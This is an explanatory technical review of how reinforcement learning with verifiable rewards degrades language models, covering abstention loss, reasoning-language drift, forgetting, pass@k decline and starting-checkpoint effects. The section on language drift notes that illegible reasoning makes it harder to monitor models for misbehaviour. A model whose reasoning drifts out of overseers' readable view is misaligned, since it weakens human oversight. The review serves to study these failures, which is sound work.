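How well the repair works depends on the model and on the share of unanswerable problems in the training set. With a 10% share, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model still refused only 4% of the UMWP questions, though its average refusal rate reached about 90% when the share rose to 30%. Larger shares also lowered accuracy on answerable problems more. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, average accuracy fell from 36% with no unanswerable problems to 25% when they made up half of the training set.

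Shi and colleagues take the improvement on SelfAware as a sign that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But all the SelfAware questions in the test were unanswerable, and the answerable tests covered only mathematics. A model that refused every factual question would also have scored 100% on SelfAware. OpenAI's o3-mini produced the training problems by editing solvable ones, and a manual check of a sample found that only about 87% of its edits were correct.

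Omitted data could also explain this result, since the original training set contained no unanswerable questions. However, a run on mathematics neither rewards nor penalises translation, whereas a reward for correct answers alone puts "I don't know" at a disadvantage on every prompt in the set. One way to separate the two explanations would be to keep the original problems and give "I don't know" a small positive reward. If refusals then survived, the reward would be the better explanation.

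### Language drift in the reasoning

Most reasoning models write out their working before they answer, but a verifiable reward usually checks only the answer, so the working can change in ways the reward doesn't measure. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with RL directly from a pre-trained checkpoint, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. An additional reward for keeping to one language made the text more readable but lowered performance. Other models have written passages that people can't follow, which makes it harder to monitor their reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

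Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, try to establish when this happens. They define a model's language drift as

$$\text{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big],$$

where $P_{\text{human}}$ is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write. Nobody can compute this distribution, but the proofs only need it to exist. They assume that prompts and responses have a limited length, that $P_{\text{human}}$, the training data and the models under study give every possible response some probability, and that some answers in the RL data are more likely than others. They treat an RL run as any series of policies whose expected reward never falls, and an SFT run as any series whose loss on the SFT data never rises.

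Their first theorem is that language drift in RL has no upper limit. The proof takes the sequence of reasoning that people are least likely to write and follows it with the most probable correct answer. It then mixes this behaviour with the starting policy:

$$\pi_n = \tfrac{1}{n+1}\,\pi_0 + \big(1-\tfrac{1}{n+1}\big)\,\pi_{\text{odd}}.$$

As $n$ grows, the reward never falls below its starting value, but the probability of every normal piece of reasoning shrinks towards zero, so the divergence grows without limit, though slowly, by about $\ln(n+1)$. When normal reasoning has a thousandth of its original probability, the divergence has grown by about 6.9 nats.

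The second theorem is that drift in SFT has a finite limit, because the model can't move too far from a fixed set of data without increasing its loss. But the limit can be enormous, so the theorem doesn't ensure that drift will be small. The bound in the proof includes the largest ratio of a response's probability in human writing to its probability in the SFT data. If some 256-token response is just 10% more probable per token in human writing, that ratio is about 40 billion.

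The third theorem has the most serious implication. For any limit $\epsilon$ on language drift, there is a looser limit $\delta$ that allows a higher reward:

$$\max_{\text{LD}(\pi)\le\delta} \text{reward}(\pi) \;>\; \max_{\text{LD}(\pi)\le\epsilon} \text{reward}(\pi).$$

The best policy always gives the most probable correct answer and never any other. People sometimes give other answers, so the divergence is infinite. Any policy within the limit therefore gets less reward than the best one, and moving it slightly towards the best one raises its reward.

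Sullivan and Koller conclude that limiting language drift also limits the maximum reward. This is true under their definition of drift, which also counts changes in the answers. Suppose people give the correct answer A 60% of the time and the wrong answer B 40% of the time. A policy that gives A 99.9% of the time has drifted by 2.09 nats, even if it writes only the reasoning that people already use to reach A, which could be perfectly readable. Raising A to 99.9999% would require another 2.8 nats of drift and improve accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

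They reply that on very hard problems, human reasoning mostly leads to wrong answers, so a model that wrote the same reasoning and then gave the right answers would be using the words to mean something different. This is a fair point about problems people almost never solve, but it is weaker where some human reasoning already leads to the right answer. They also acknowledge that the theorems don't show how much drift a useful level of reward requires, or that a particular RL run will drift more than an SFT run. They have not yet tested the third theorem experimentally.

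They suggest that whether drift occurs in practice depends on whether the task is new to the model. If the starting checkpoint can already solve the task, RL can just make the successful responses more common. If not, RL has to find new behaviour, and because the reward ignores the wording, some of that behaviour may be new language.

To test this, they trained three pre-trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, using both SFT and a variant of GRPO, with five seeds for each. To measure legibility, they cut off each reasoning trace at ten points and asked three other models to predict the final answer from the remaining part, without seeing the question. They scored the reasoning as more legible the more often these predictions matched the trained model's final answer.

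Llama and Gemma could barely do the task at first. Their reasoning was harder to follow after RL than after SFT, with a difference of 0.24 for Llama and 0.17 for Gemma on a summary measure. The gap remained when the researchers compared checkpoints with similar accuracy. Qwen already gave the correct answer to 41% of the problems on its first attempt but then kept inventing new questions, so much of what it needed to learn was to stop. Its reasoning was about equally legible after RL and SFT.

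Copies of Llama and Gemma trained with RL from different seeds were also worse at following one another's reasoning than the SFT copies were. RL therefore seems to have changed each copy's language differently.

However, the comparison is with SFT models, which had just learned from worked solutions in a clear and regular style, so the results don't show that RL made the reasoning less legible than it was at the starting checkpoint. The evidence about new tasks also comes from only three models and one dataset, and Qwen differs from the other two models in more than its initial ability. If the pattern holds, the reward allows the language to drift, and how far RL makes it drift depends on how hard the task is for the starting checkpoint.

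## The view that RL narrows its own training data

In RL, the policy writes the responses it trains on, so every update changes the next batch, even if the prompts stay the same. Each update also changes which prompts have any effect on training. On this view, training gradually stops covering some of what the model could do, even when the data and reward were well chosen and the checker makes no mistakes.

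Shen and colleagues call the result endogenous forgetting, meaning forgetting that originates inside the training run. The more familiar kind happens when someone trains the model on a new task and it gets worse at the old one.

### How a fixed set of prompts becomes a changing one

GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses that are all right or all wrong, because every advantage is then zero. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, the chance that a group of eight contains both right and wrong responses is

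$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8.$$

A prompt that the model solves 30% of the time gives a signal in about 94% of groups, while one it solves 1% or 99% of the time gives a signal in about 8%. Even when all prompts are sampled equally often, some therefore give a signal far more often than others, and the balance shifts as the policy improves. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 epochs on the same mathematics problems, with eight responses to each. The share of problems with seven or eight correct responses rose from 16.0% to 64.3%.

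The model's success rate on a prompt that gives no signal can still change, because updates for other prompts move the parameters it depends on. Suppose these updates lower the success rate on an easy prompt from 99% to 80%. The chance of a mixed group, with both correct and incorrect answers, rises from 8% to 83%, so training can soon correct the drop. If they instead lower the success rate on a harder prompt from 10% to 0.1%, the chance of a mixed group falls from 57% to 0.8%, leaving few opportunities to correct it. Success rates on easy prompts should therefore fluctuate, while those on hard prompts can fall to near zero and never recover.

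The effect extends beyond GRPO's advantage calculation. Some recipes explicitly select their training data by discarding uniform groups and filling the batch with mixed ones. PPO estimates advantages with a separate network, so it can still learn from a uniform group, but the responses it trains on also change with the policy.

### The same successes in two orders

Shen and colleagues tested whether the changing data does harm by itself, separately from RL training. They first ran GRPO on logic puzzles, competition mathematics and short programming tasks, using models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, and saved every response with a positive advantage. They then used SFT to train two fresh copies of the starting checkpoint on those responses in a single pass. One copy received the responses in the order RL had produced them, and the other received the same responses shuffled, with the same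 settings.

Each cell of the table gives the result for the original order, then the result for the shuffled order. As before, attained gain is the average rise to each prompt's best success rate, and unrecovered loss is the fall from that rate.

| Task and model | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@64 (%) | Attained gain (points) | Unrecovered loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Qwen2.5 3B | 51.0 / 47.9 | 79.6 / 79.2 | 54.0 / 48.6 | 9.5 / 7.2 |
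| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 3B | 23.2 / 26.0 | 51.9 / 59.4 | 15.6 / 14.0 | 7.9 / 3.6 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.2 3B | 21.5 / 22.2 | 46.8 / 52.1 | 16.5 / 14.3 | 7.3 / 4.4 |
| Programming, Qwen2.5 3B | 66.1 / 64.8 | 84.7 / 85.1 | 28.4 / 25.4 | 4.7 / 2.9 |
| Programming, Llama 3.2 3B | 53.2 / 57.0 | 71.2 / 77.6 | 41.8 / 37.5 | 12.4 / 4.3 |
| Programming, Qwen3 1.7B | 61.7 / 62.8 | 77.6 / 79.3 | 36.8 / 33.4 | 7.3 / 2.8 |

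In every setting, the original order produced larger gains along the way but also larger losses. In four of the six, the extra losses outweighed the extra gains, so the final pass@1 was lower. For Llama on programming, Shen and colleagues also tracked how well each copy predicted the saved responses. Both copies fitted the newest batch about equally well, but on older batches the copy trained in the original order stopped improving and then got slightly worse.

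The model probably forgets easy prompts partly because its responses change, not only because those prompts drop out of training once every response is right. When Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the successes from all-correct groups left in, the original order still caused more forgetting in all six settings.

The order of the data explains only part of the damage. Before this training, Qwen2.5 solved 63.6% of the mathematics problems within 64 attempts. Shuffled training lowered that to 59.4% and ordered training to 51.9%, so order accounts for about two thirds of the loss. For Qwen3 on programming, it accounts for about a quarter. The rest came from training on the model's own successes, regardless of their order. The experiment used SFT, which lacks the negative advantages that RL uses to make wrong responses less likely, so it shows that order can cause forgetting but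 not how much of RL's forgetting it causes.

### Losing prompts the model had mastered

Gains and losses were both large in the RL runs. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained 28.2 points on mathematics over the course of training but had lost 17.5 of them, more than half, by the end. Its net improvement was 10.7 points.

A prompt's best score across many checkpoints is partly luck, so such figures can overstate forgetting. If a model always solves a problem half the time, ten noisy measurements will include some above one half, and the last will look like a decline from the best. Shen and colleagues correct for this by picking the best checkpoint with half of the sampled responses and scoring it with the other half. The corrected figure tends to understate forgetting, but it still showed substantial losses on prompts from the mathematics training set, so the model was forgetting problems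 it was being trained on. Losses on the programming training set were small. That set has only 320 questions, so a run returns to each one often and has more chances to reverse a decline.

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, describe the same process as correct-set turnover. They call a prompt mastered when every response in its group is correct. If $M_t$ is the set of mastered prompts at step $t$, the retention rate after another $\Delta$ steps is

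$$\frac{|M_t \cap M_{t+\Delta}|}{|M_t|}.$$

During training, the model learns to solve some prompts and stops solving others, but accuracy measures only the net change. In one GRPO run on questions about images, validation accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps, while the number of questions the model had once solved and now got wrong continued to rise.

When Qin and colleagues returned to training prompts the model had mastered, 269 of 1,275 groups of responses (21%) contained at least one wrong response. This is limited evidence of forgetting, because a model with a steady 97% success rate on a prompt would give at least one wrong response in a group of eight about 22% of the time. The records also come from a run using their method, which puts a prompt back in the queue whenever the model gets it wrong again, so prompts the model answers inconsistently can appear more than once.

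In a second experiment that handles the noise better, Qin and colleagues started from one checkpoint and returned to the same mastered prompts either immediately or after 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. The longer they waited, the further retention fell below that of prompts reviewed immediately. Random variation between samples would not grow with the delay, so performance on the mastered prompts really was drifting.

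### A run that lost its signal

The clearest example of an RL run cutting off its own training data comes from Cryptarithm, a puzzle in which the solver assigns digits to letters to make an addition correct. Shen and colleagues generated about 22,000 training puzzles with three letters each. Before RL, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 solved 0.4% of test puzzles in one attempt and 22.4% within 64 attempts.

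Standard RL stopped improving within about 150 steps. The share of training puzzles with both correct and incorrect attempts in their group dropped to zero, and the model finished at 31.8% on both pass@1 and pass@64. The two scores can match only if the model solves nearly every puzzle either always or never, so more sampling solves no new puzzles and GRPO gets no training signal. The same setup with earlier successes mixed back into training reached 58.6%, so the lower ceiling was not due to the puzzles.

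The final model was far better than its starting checkpoint, so on average this was a lost opportunity rather than a regression. The unrecovered loss was only 0.2 points, but that figure hides larger losses on the puzzles that mattered, which are visible only over many attempts. Reducing the success rate on a puzzle from 1% to zero lowers pass@1 on that puzzle by one point but pass@64 by 47 points.

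### How pass@k can fall while pass@1 rises

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. In practice, researchers draw $n$ responses, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the chance that a random selection of $k$ of them includes a success:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

With two correct responses out of eight, for example, pass@4 is $1 - 15/70$, or about 79%.

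Pass@1 and pass@k rise and fall together on any single problem, but their averages over a set of problems can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves two problems with probabilities 0.5 and 0.05, and RL changes these to 0.95 and 0. The average pass@1 rises from 0.275 to 0.475, while the average pass@64 falls from about 0.98 to 0.5. Losing the second problem does not increase the reward, since the average reward would have been higher, at 0.5, if that problem's probability had stayed at 0.05.

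The example also shows that pass@k falls only when some problems become harder for the model to solve, and that a loss of variety in its solutions is not enough to lower it. A model that used to solve a problem in five ways and now solves it every time in the same way has a higher pass@k than before. Someone who asks for a single answer may never notice a fall in pass@k, but it matters to a developer who samples a hundred programs and keeps the one that passes the tests.

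Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared RL-trained models with their starting checkpoints in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The starting checkpoints were pre-trained models for mathematics and mostly instruction-tuned models for the other two. The RL-trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but fewer when allowed tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led its RL-trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts.

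They also followed a single GRPO run of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 2,000 competition problems:

| Step | Training problems: pass@1 / pass@256 (%) | New problems: pass@1 / pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 |

The decline on the training problems matters most for this view. The run never left those problems out, and its reward used the same check as the test, yet the model became unable to solve some of them within 256 attempts. The decline was modest, at 2.9 points. Yue and colleagues also tested five other RL algorithms, each at a single point in training. On new problems, pass@256 was level with or slightly above the starting model's for three of them and about two points below it for the other two.

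Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the starting models' advantage. A model can reach a correct answer through invalid reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. They also raised the RL model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the starting model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's.

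Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL adds no new reasoning and only makes the model quicker to find solutions it already had. Given enough attempts, the starting model could solve 23 of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 competition. The RL model could solve 19, all of which the starting model could also solve. The direct evidence about reasoning is thinner because it covers only two problems. On those, the RL model's responses were ones the starting model would readily have produced.

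Shen and colleagues' results suggest that this conclusion is too broad. Pass@64 fell 5.8 to 17.5 points below the starting checkpoint in all their mathematics and programming runs, but it rose from 76.4% to 98.0% on the logic puzzles and from 22.4% to 31.8% on Cryptarithm. RL can evidently help a model solve more problems within 64 attempts when the training puzzles closely resemble the test, though the starting model might catch up if given thousands of attempts.

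### Whether longer training recovers the losses

Three replies to Yue and colleagues accept that pass@k can fall but dispute what the fall means. The most optimistic is that the training runs were too short. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* that RL first narrows a model's abilities and later expands them.

Their argument concerns logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities. If option $v$ has probability $\pi(v)$ and advantage $\hat A(v)$, the expected change in its logit at learning rate $\eta$ is

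$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_v] = \eta\,\pi(v)\big(\hat A(v) - \bar A\big),$$

where $\bar A$ is the average advantage of all the options, weighted by their probabilities. When the baseline is the policy's own average reward, $\bar A$ is zero and the change is $\eta\,\pi(v)\hat A(v)$, so a rare option learns slowly however good it is. Suppose a model begins a geometry problem with algebra 60% of the time, with vectors 1% of the time and with a hopeless method otherwise. Algebra leads to the right answer half the time and vectors always do. The average reward is 0.31. For each unit of learning rate, algebra's logit rises by 0.114 and that of vectors by 0.007, so algebra takes over. Once it reaches 98%, with 1% for each of the others, the average reward is 0.50 and algebra has no advantage left. Vectors still have one, and from then on they gain.

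The second stage happens only if the rare option is better than the common one. If algebra and vectors both always worked, algebra would keep gaining about 98 times as fast at those probabilities. The policy must also keep sampling vectors. At a probability of 1%, they appear in 8% of groups of eight, but at 0.01% they appear in less than 0.1% of groups.

Yao and colleagues show the complete sequence in a simulation with three options, but their language-model results are more ambiguous. After GRPO training on mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math matched or beat its starting pass@256 on four of five tests. Its pass@256 fell from 100.0% to 90.6% on the fifth, MMLU-Pro, which covers other subjects. Two of the four were competitions with only 30 problems each, so a single problem changes the score by 3.3 percentage points. None of these comparisons shows coverage falling and then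 recovering within a single run.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues followed the same starting model over a long run and found that coverage declined. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only slightly, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. These results do not rule out a recovery after more training or with a different recipe.

### Gains hidden by larger losses

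Chen, Zheng and colleagues nevertheless think Yue and colleagues drew the wrong conclusion. A falling average shows only that losses exceed gains, and RL could still be teaching the model new things. To check, they looked individually at 976 problems outside the training set. The starting model had solved 711 of them at least once in 256 attempts. By epoch 20, the trained model had gained 38 of the remaining 265 and lost 152 of the 711.

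Some of this turnover is chance. A problem with a true success rate of 0.2% yields no success in 256 attempts about 60% of the time, so it can seem to appear or vanish without any change in the model. Chen, Zheng and colleagues work out how often that would happen. If the success rate has not changed and two sets of 256 attempts contain $c$ successes between them, the probability that all of them fall in the later set is

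$$\frac{\binom{256}{c}}{\binom{512}{c}},$$

which is 50% for one success and about 3% for five. Only 3 of the 38 gains involved five or more successes, which could easily be chance with so many problems under test. By the same standard, 32 of the 152 losses were solid. The data therefore supports the losses much better than the hidden gains.

Their explanation for the losses is overtraining. One success in eight suggests a success rate of about 12.5%, at which pass@256 is already practically 100%. Further training on that problem can make the model more reliable but can't extend what it solves in 256 attempts. The formula for the benefit of a small increase in $p$ makes the same point:

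$$\frac{d}{dp}\big[1-(1-p)^k\big] = k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

The derivative of pass@$k$ with respect to a problem's success rate $p$ is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. At $k=256$, this is 256 when $p$ is zero and about $4\times10^{-13}$ when $p$ is one eighth. Most updates in an ordinary run go to problems like the second, and each update still changes the shared parameters.

One success in eight can also be a fluke on a problem the model solves far less often than that, and such a success would be valuable for training. Still, Chen, Zheng and colleagues tested a prediction of this account by training only on problems with no success among the eight responses. GRPO would get no training signal from these problems, so they gave each wrong response a reward of −1 without subtracting the group average, which pushes the policy away from the responses it has just tried. Pass@256 rose above the starting model's on the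 harder benchmarks, whereas training only on problems with more successes tended to lower it. Each result comes from a single run.

### Rare solutions that training never sees

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) locates the damage in what it calls boundary prompts, which the starting model solves less than 10% of the time but would probably solve within 256 attempts. If the success rate is 1%, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no success. Those groups reinforce neither right nor wrong answers, while training on easier prompts continues to change the model. If the policy drifts far enough before a success turns up, it may never produce one.

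This fits the difference between easy and hard prompts described earlier. It also explains why raising the temperature helps so little, since added randomness cannot bring back a solution whose probability is close to zero. Larger groups should help, because 32 responses would include a success 28% of the time instead of 8%. Yue and colleagues found a higher pass@128 with groups of 32, but they stopped that run early, at 220 steps, so the model also had less time to lose solutions.

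Zhou's measurements are less reliable than the argument. Zhou reports that GRPO lowered pass@256 on boundary prompts by 39 points across three runs. But on two benchmarks, the scores for the starting model and one of the GRPO runs match Yue and colleagues' figures to the decimal, even though Zhou describes a longer run with a different batch size. These scores can't count as an independent replication. The appendix also lists about 201 lost prompts overall but 654 among boundary prompts alone, which is impossible if both counts cover the same set.

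The two 2026 papers recommend almost opposite treatments for a prompt with eight wrong responses. Chen, Zheng and colleagues train hardest on such prompts. Zhou excludes a prompt from RL if the starting model fails it all eight times, and instead keeps the policy close to the starting model on that prompt. Both papers report a higher pass@256 than ordinary GRPO, so improvement alone doesn't show which explanation of the cause is right.

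All sides agree that RL strengthens what the policy already samples often, and that the problems a model stops solving are mostly ones it rarely solved before RL. They disagree about whether RL also adds solutions and whether losses reverse with time. To settle the first question, researchers would need many more attempts per problem, because telling a success rate of 0.1% from zero with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 attempts, more than ten times the usual number. To settle the second, they would need to follow the same problems through a run of thousands of steps and count gains and losses separately. Varying only the group size, with equal training, would test whether missing successes cause the losses. The existing experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't establish a limit on what RL can teach a larger model.

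### When the responses come from a slightly different model

Another mismatch can arise within a run because RL systems usually generate responses with one program and update the weights with another. Chen, Zheng and colleagues, for instance, used vLLM, which specialises in fast generation, to produce responses and FSDP, which spreads a model across several processors, to train. Both programs use the same parameters, but they do the arithmetic differently and round at different points, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

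The policy gradient assumes that responses come from the policy $\pi$ that the trainer is updating. They actually come from the generator's version, $\mu$. An exact correction would multiply each response's contribution by

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)} = \prod_t \frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Small errors compound over a long response. With random differences of about 1% per token, this ratio is typically off by a factor of 1.7 after 3,072 tokens, the longest response Chen, Zheng and colleagues allowed. A difference of 0.1% per token produces a factor of 22 over the same length if it always goes in the same direction. Models that route each token to one of several specialised subnetworks are especially prone to these errors, because a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different subnetwork. GRPO's clip may not catch the errors, because many systems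 recompute the old probabilities with the training program, so both probabilities in the clipped ratio come from that program.

Responses can also come from an outdated policy. Chen, Zheng and colleagues generated responses to 1,024 prompts at a time and updated the model on 128 prompts at a time, so the last of the eight updates used responses from a policy seven updates old. The delay can be longer in systems that generate responses while training continues. The clip does help here, because its ratio reflects the difference between the current policy and the one that generated the responses, but stale samples may still weaken the protection against forgetting that on-policy data seems to give.

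These errors are one possible explanation for why a run that has been going well suddenly fails. Microsoft's rStar2-Agent, a 14-billion-parameter model from 2025 that writes and runs Python code while it solves mathematics problems, reached its peak accuracy after 510 RL steps. Its developers reported that training collapsed when they continued, and suspected that the model had reached the limit of what its pre-training allowed. Shen and colleagues saw GRPO collapse on mathematics at learning rates of $3\times10^{-6}$ and above, but not at lower ones, which suggests that the size of the updates caused the collapse in that case.

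A falling reward curve looks much the same whether the run has used up its useful prompts or the mismatch between the two programs has grown, but a researcher could distinguish these causes using the logs. If the run has narrowed its own data, the share of mixed groups should shrink before the reward falls. If the mismatch is the cause, the gap between the programs' probabilities should widen first, and repeating the run with the ratio above as a correction should prevent the collapse.

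## The view that the fault lies in the starting checkpoint or the test

The first four views are different explanations of how RL damages a model. A fifth view is that RL may not be at fault. SFT may have harmed the model before RL began, or left it in a state from which RL could hardly succeed. In other cases the model may not have got worse at all, and only looks worse because of the test.

### Losses that came before RL

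Shi and colleagues found that RL made models less willing to answer "I don't know", but SFT may do the same. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports how many factual questions several released models left unanswered. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136. A model of the same size trained through SFT on DeepSeek R1's reasoning left 102, and an RL-trained reasoning model left 103. At 32 billion parameters, the counts were 2,492, 76 and 63. Anyone who compared only the instruction-tuned model with the RL-trained one would blame RL for a change that SFT seems to produce by itself.

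These are separate releases, not successive checkpoints of one run, so the counts can't be used to tell which stage was responsible. Shi and colleagues also saw refusals fall with no SFT in between, so either stage can evidently cause this loss.

### When the best SFT checkpoint is the worst start

Developers usually save several checkpoints during SFT and start RL from the one with the highest score. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) tested this practice on programming. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B with SFT on 5,000 problems for up to 5.8 epochs, saved five checkpoints, and ran the same 400 steps of GRPO from each, with three random seeds. They repeated this with four checkpoints of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B.

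They also measured each checkpoint's entropy, which is the spread of its probabilities over the possible next tokens $v$:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v.$$

A model that is certain of the next token has an entropy of zero. The entropy is 0.23 nats if the model gives 94% probability to one token and 6% to another, and 0.12 nats if the split is 97.5% and 2.5%. Aphale and Liu measured entropy only where the response begins, so it is a rough guide to how varied whole programs are.

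The table gives averages over the three seeds on 40 test problems. The highest pass@10 during RL comes from 20 samples per problem, and the other scores come from 128.

| Model and SFT epochs | Entropy (nats) | Pass@1 before RL | Highest pass@10 during RL | Pass@10 before / after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 66.3% / 59.7% |
| Qwen, 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 66.0% / 64.3% |
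| Qwen, 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% | 65.5% / 59.4% |
| Qwen, 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 67.5% / 56.6% |
| Qwen, 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 70.0% / 55.3% |
| DeepSeek, 1.0 | 0.399 | 35.1% | 86.1% | 83.8% / 84.1% |
| DeepSeek, 1.9 | 0.274 | 38.3% | 89.1% | 86.0% / 88.4% |
| DeepSeek, 3.8 | 0.285 | 41.3% | 88.1% | 85.2% / 87.0% |
| DeepSeek, 5.8 | 0.185 | 41.3% | 88.8% | 85.4% / 87.5% |

Longer SFT raised Qwen's pass@1 but lowered the best pass@10 it reached during RL. The checkpoint a developer would normally pick, trained for 5.8 epochs, was the worst starting point for RL in all three seeds.

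Aphale and Liu explain this through groups whose responses are all right or all wrong, which give GRPO no signal. They calculate the success rate $p$ at which half of all groups of eight are like this:

$$(1-p)^8 + p^8 = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad p \approx 0.083.$$

When pass@1 is below 8.3%, most groups of 8 give no training signal. The threshold is 4.2% for groups of 16 and 2.1% for groups of 32. In one seed, pass@1 for the Qwen model with 5.8 epochs of SFT fell to 8.5% by step 50 and 2.0% by step 200. At 2.0%, about 85% of groups of 8 would have given no signal. All the DeepSeek checkpoints started at 35% or more, far above the threshold.

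The threshold explains why a model might get stuck better than why this model got worse. By the same formula, most groups still gave a signal while pass@1 was dropping towards 8.5%, and a group without a signal should leave the model roughly unchanged. Aphale and Liu suggest that weight decay and leftover momentum in the optimiser caused the decline, but did not test this. The model also recovered a little afterwards, with pass@10 rising from 17.6% at step 200 to 33.1% at step 400.

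The size of the reversal is also uncertain. In the same seed, the model with one epoch of SFT reached a peak pass@10 of 82.4% and stayed within 5% of it until the end of training, but the average in the larger test after RL was 59.7%. The gap between the shallowest and deepest Qwen checkpoints is 32.5 points by the best score during RL but only 4.4 points in the larger test. The 5.8-epoch checkpoint scores lowest on both measurements.

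This only partly supports blaming the checkpoint. Every Qwen run lowered pass@10, by 1.7 to 14.8 points, so the loss happened during RL, although SFT affected its size. The DeepSeek models all improved, by 0.3 to 2.4 points, after the same amounts of SFT. Low starting entropy does not explain the difference between the families, because DeepSeek improved from a start at 0.185 nats, which is lower than the 0.227 nats from which Qwen declined.

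Label smoothing was meant to restore the lost entropy. It changes the SFT target so that the model keeps a small share of its probability spread evenly over all tokens. With it, the 5.8-epoch checkpoint reached a pass@1 of 60.0% before RL, by far the highest of any checkpoint, but its pass@10 during RL never exceeded 21.4%. Pass@10 can't be lower than pass@1 for the same policy, so RL must have destroyed most of that ability before the first test at step 50. In their conference slides, Aphale and Liu conclude that a developer has to fix such a checkpoint before RL. Label smoothing was a fix applied before RL, but in this single run it made the outcome worse.

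### Better ways to choose a starting checkpoint

In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) examined the same practice in mathematics on a much larger scale, training hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters. More passes over the same SFT data kept raising the score after SFT, but not the score after RL. The 12-billion-parameter Mistral model's score after SFT rose through four epochs, but its score after RL levelled off after two. The more epochs of SFT Qwen3-4B received, the lower it scored after RL, even though SFT had raised its score well above the pre-trained model's. In some cases, RL worked much better without SFT.

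The choice of examples had a similar effect. SFT on the shortest worked solutions raised scores fastest, probably because those solutions resembled what the model already wrote, but models trained this way gained less from RL. But repeating examples sometimes helped. In most experiments with equal compute, two epochs on half the examples beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after RL.

Kang and colleagues found that pass@64 and the SFT loss on examples kept out of training were better predictors of the final score. That loss can rise while accuracy is still improving, because mistakes add more to it as the model grows more certain. The table shows how well each measure ranked the models, where 1 means the ranking exactly matched the order of their scores after RL.

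| What varied in SFT | Model | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | n/a | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral 12B | 0.70 | n/a | 0.98 |

Pass@1 was still a fairly good guide here, unlike in the Qwen programming runs, where a higher pass@1 went with a worse result. Pass@64 would not have helped much in those runs, because it stayed between 89.7% and 93.2% at every depth of SFT.

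These experiments show that a poor starting checkpoint limits what RL can add. They provide less evidence about regressions, because Kang and colleagues scored each RL run by its best checkpoint, so a model that improved and then collapsed would still look successful.

### RL that repairs what SFT damaged

If SFT can do hidden harm, RL should sometimes undo it. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on tasks that included a card game where the player combines four numbers to make 24. With 5, 4, 10 and 7, for example, one answer is (7 − 5) × 10 + 4. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training. The researchers then changed these values to 11, 12 and 13 to measure out-of-distribution accuracy, meaning accuracy under conditions that differ from training.

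The 11-billion-parameter Llama model was most accurate under the new values at checkpoint 140 of 1,100. That accuracy then declined while its loss and accuracy on the original game were still improving, so the usual signs of overfitting were absent. RL from the final SFT checkpoint recovered much of the lost accuracy but never raised it above the earlier peak.

RL improved the model relative to checkpoint 1,100, but the finished model is still worse than checkpoint 140. Someone who had saved only that early checkpoint might blame RL for a decline that SFT caused. RL itself did slightly lower accuracy under the original rules.

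Jin and colleagues think RL helps partly because many hands have several correct equations. SFT lowers the probability of every equation except the one in its data, while RL's checker rewards any correct equation. RL repaired the model only when it started from SFT checkpoints between about 420 and 1,200, where the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of the original problems and PPO received a mixture of successes and failures.

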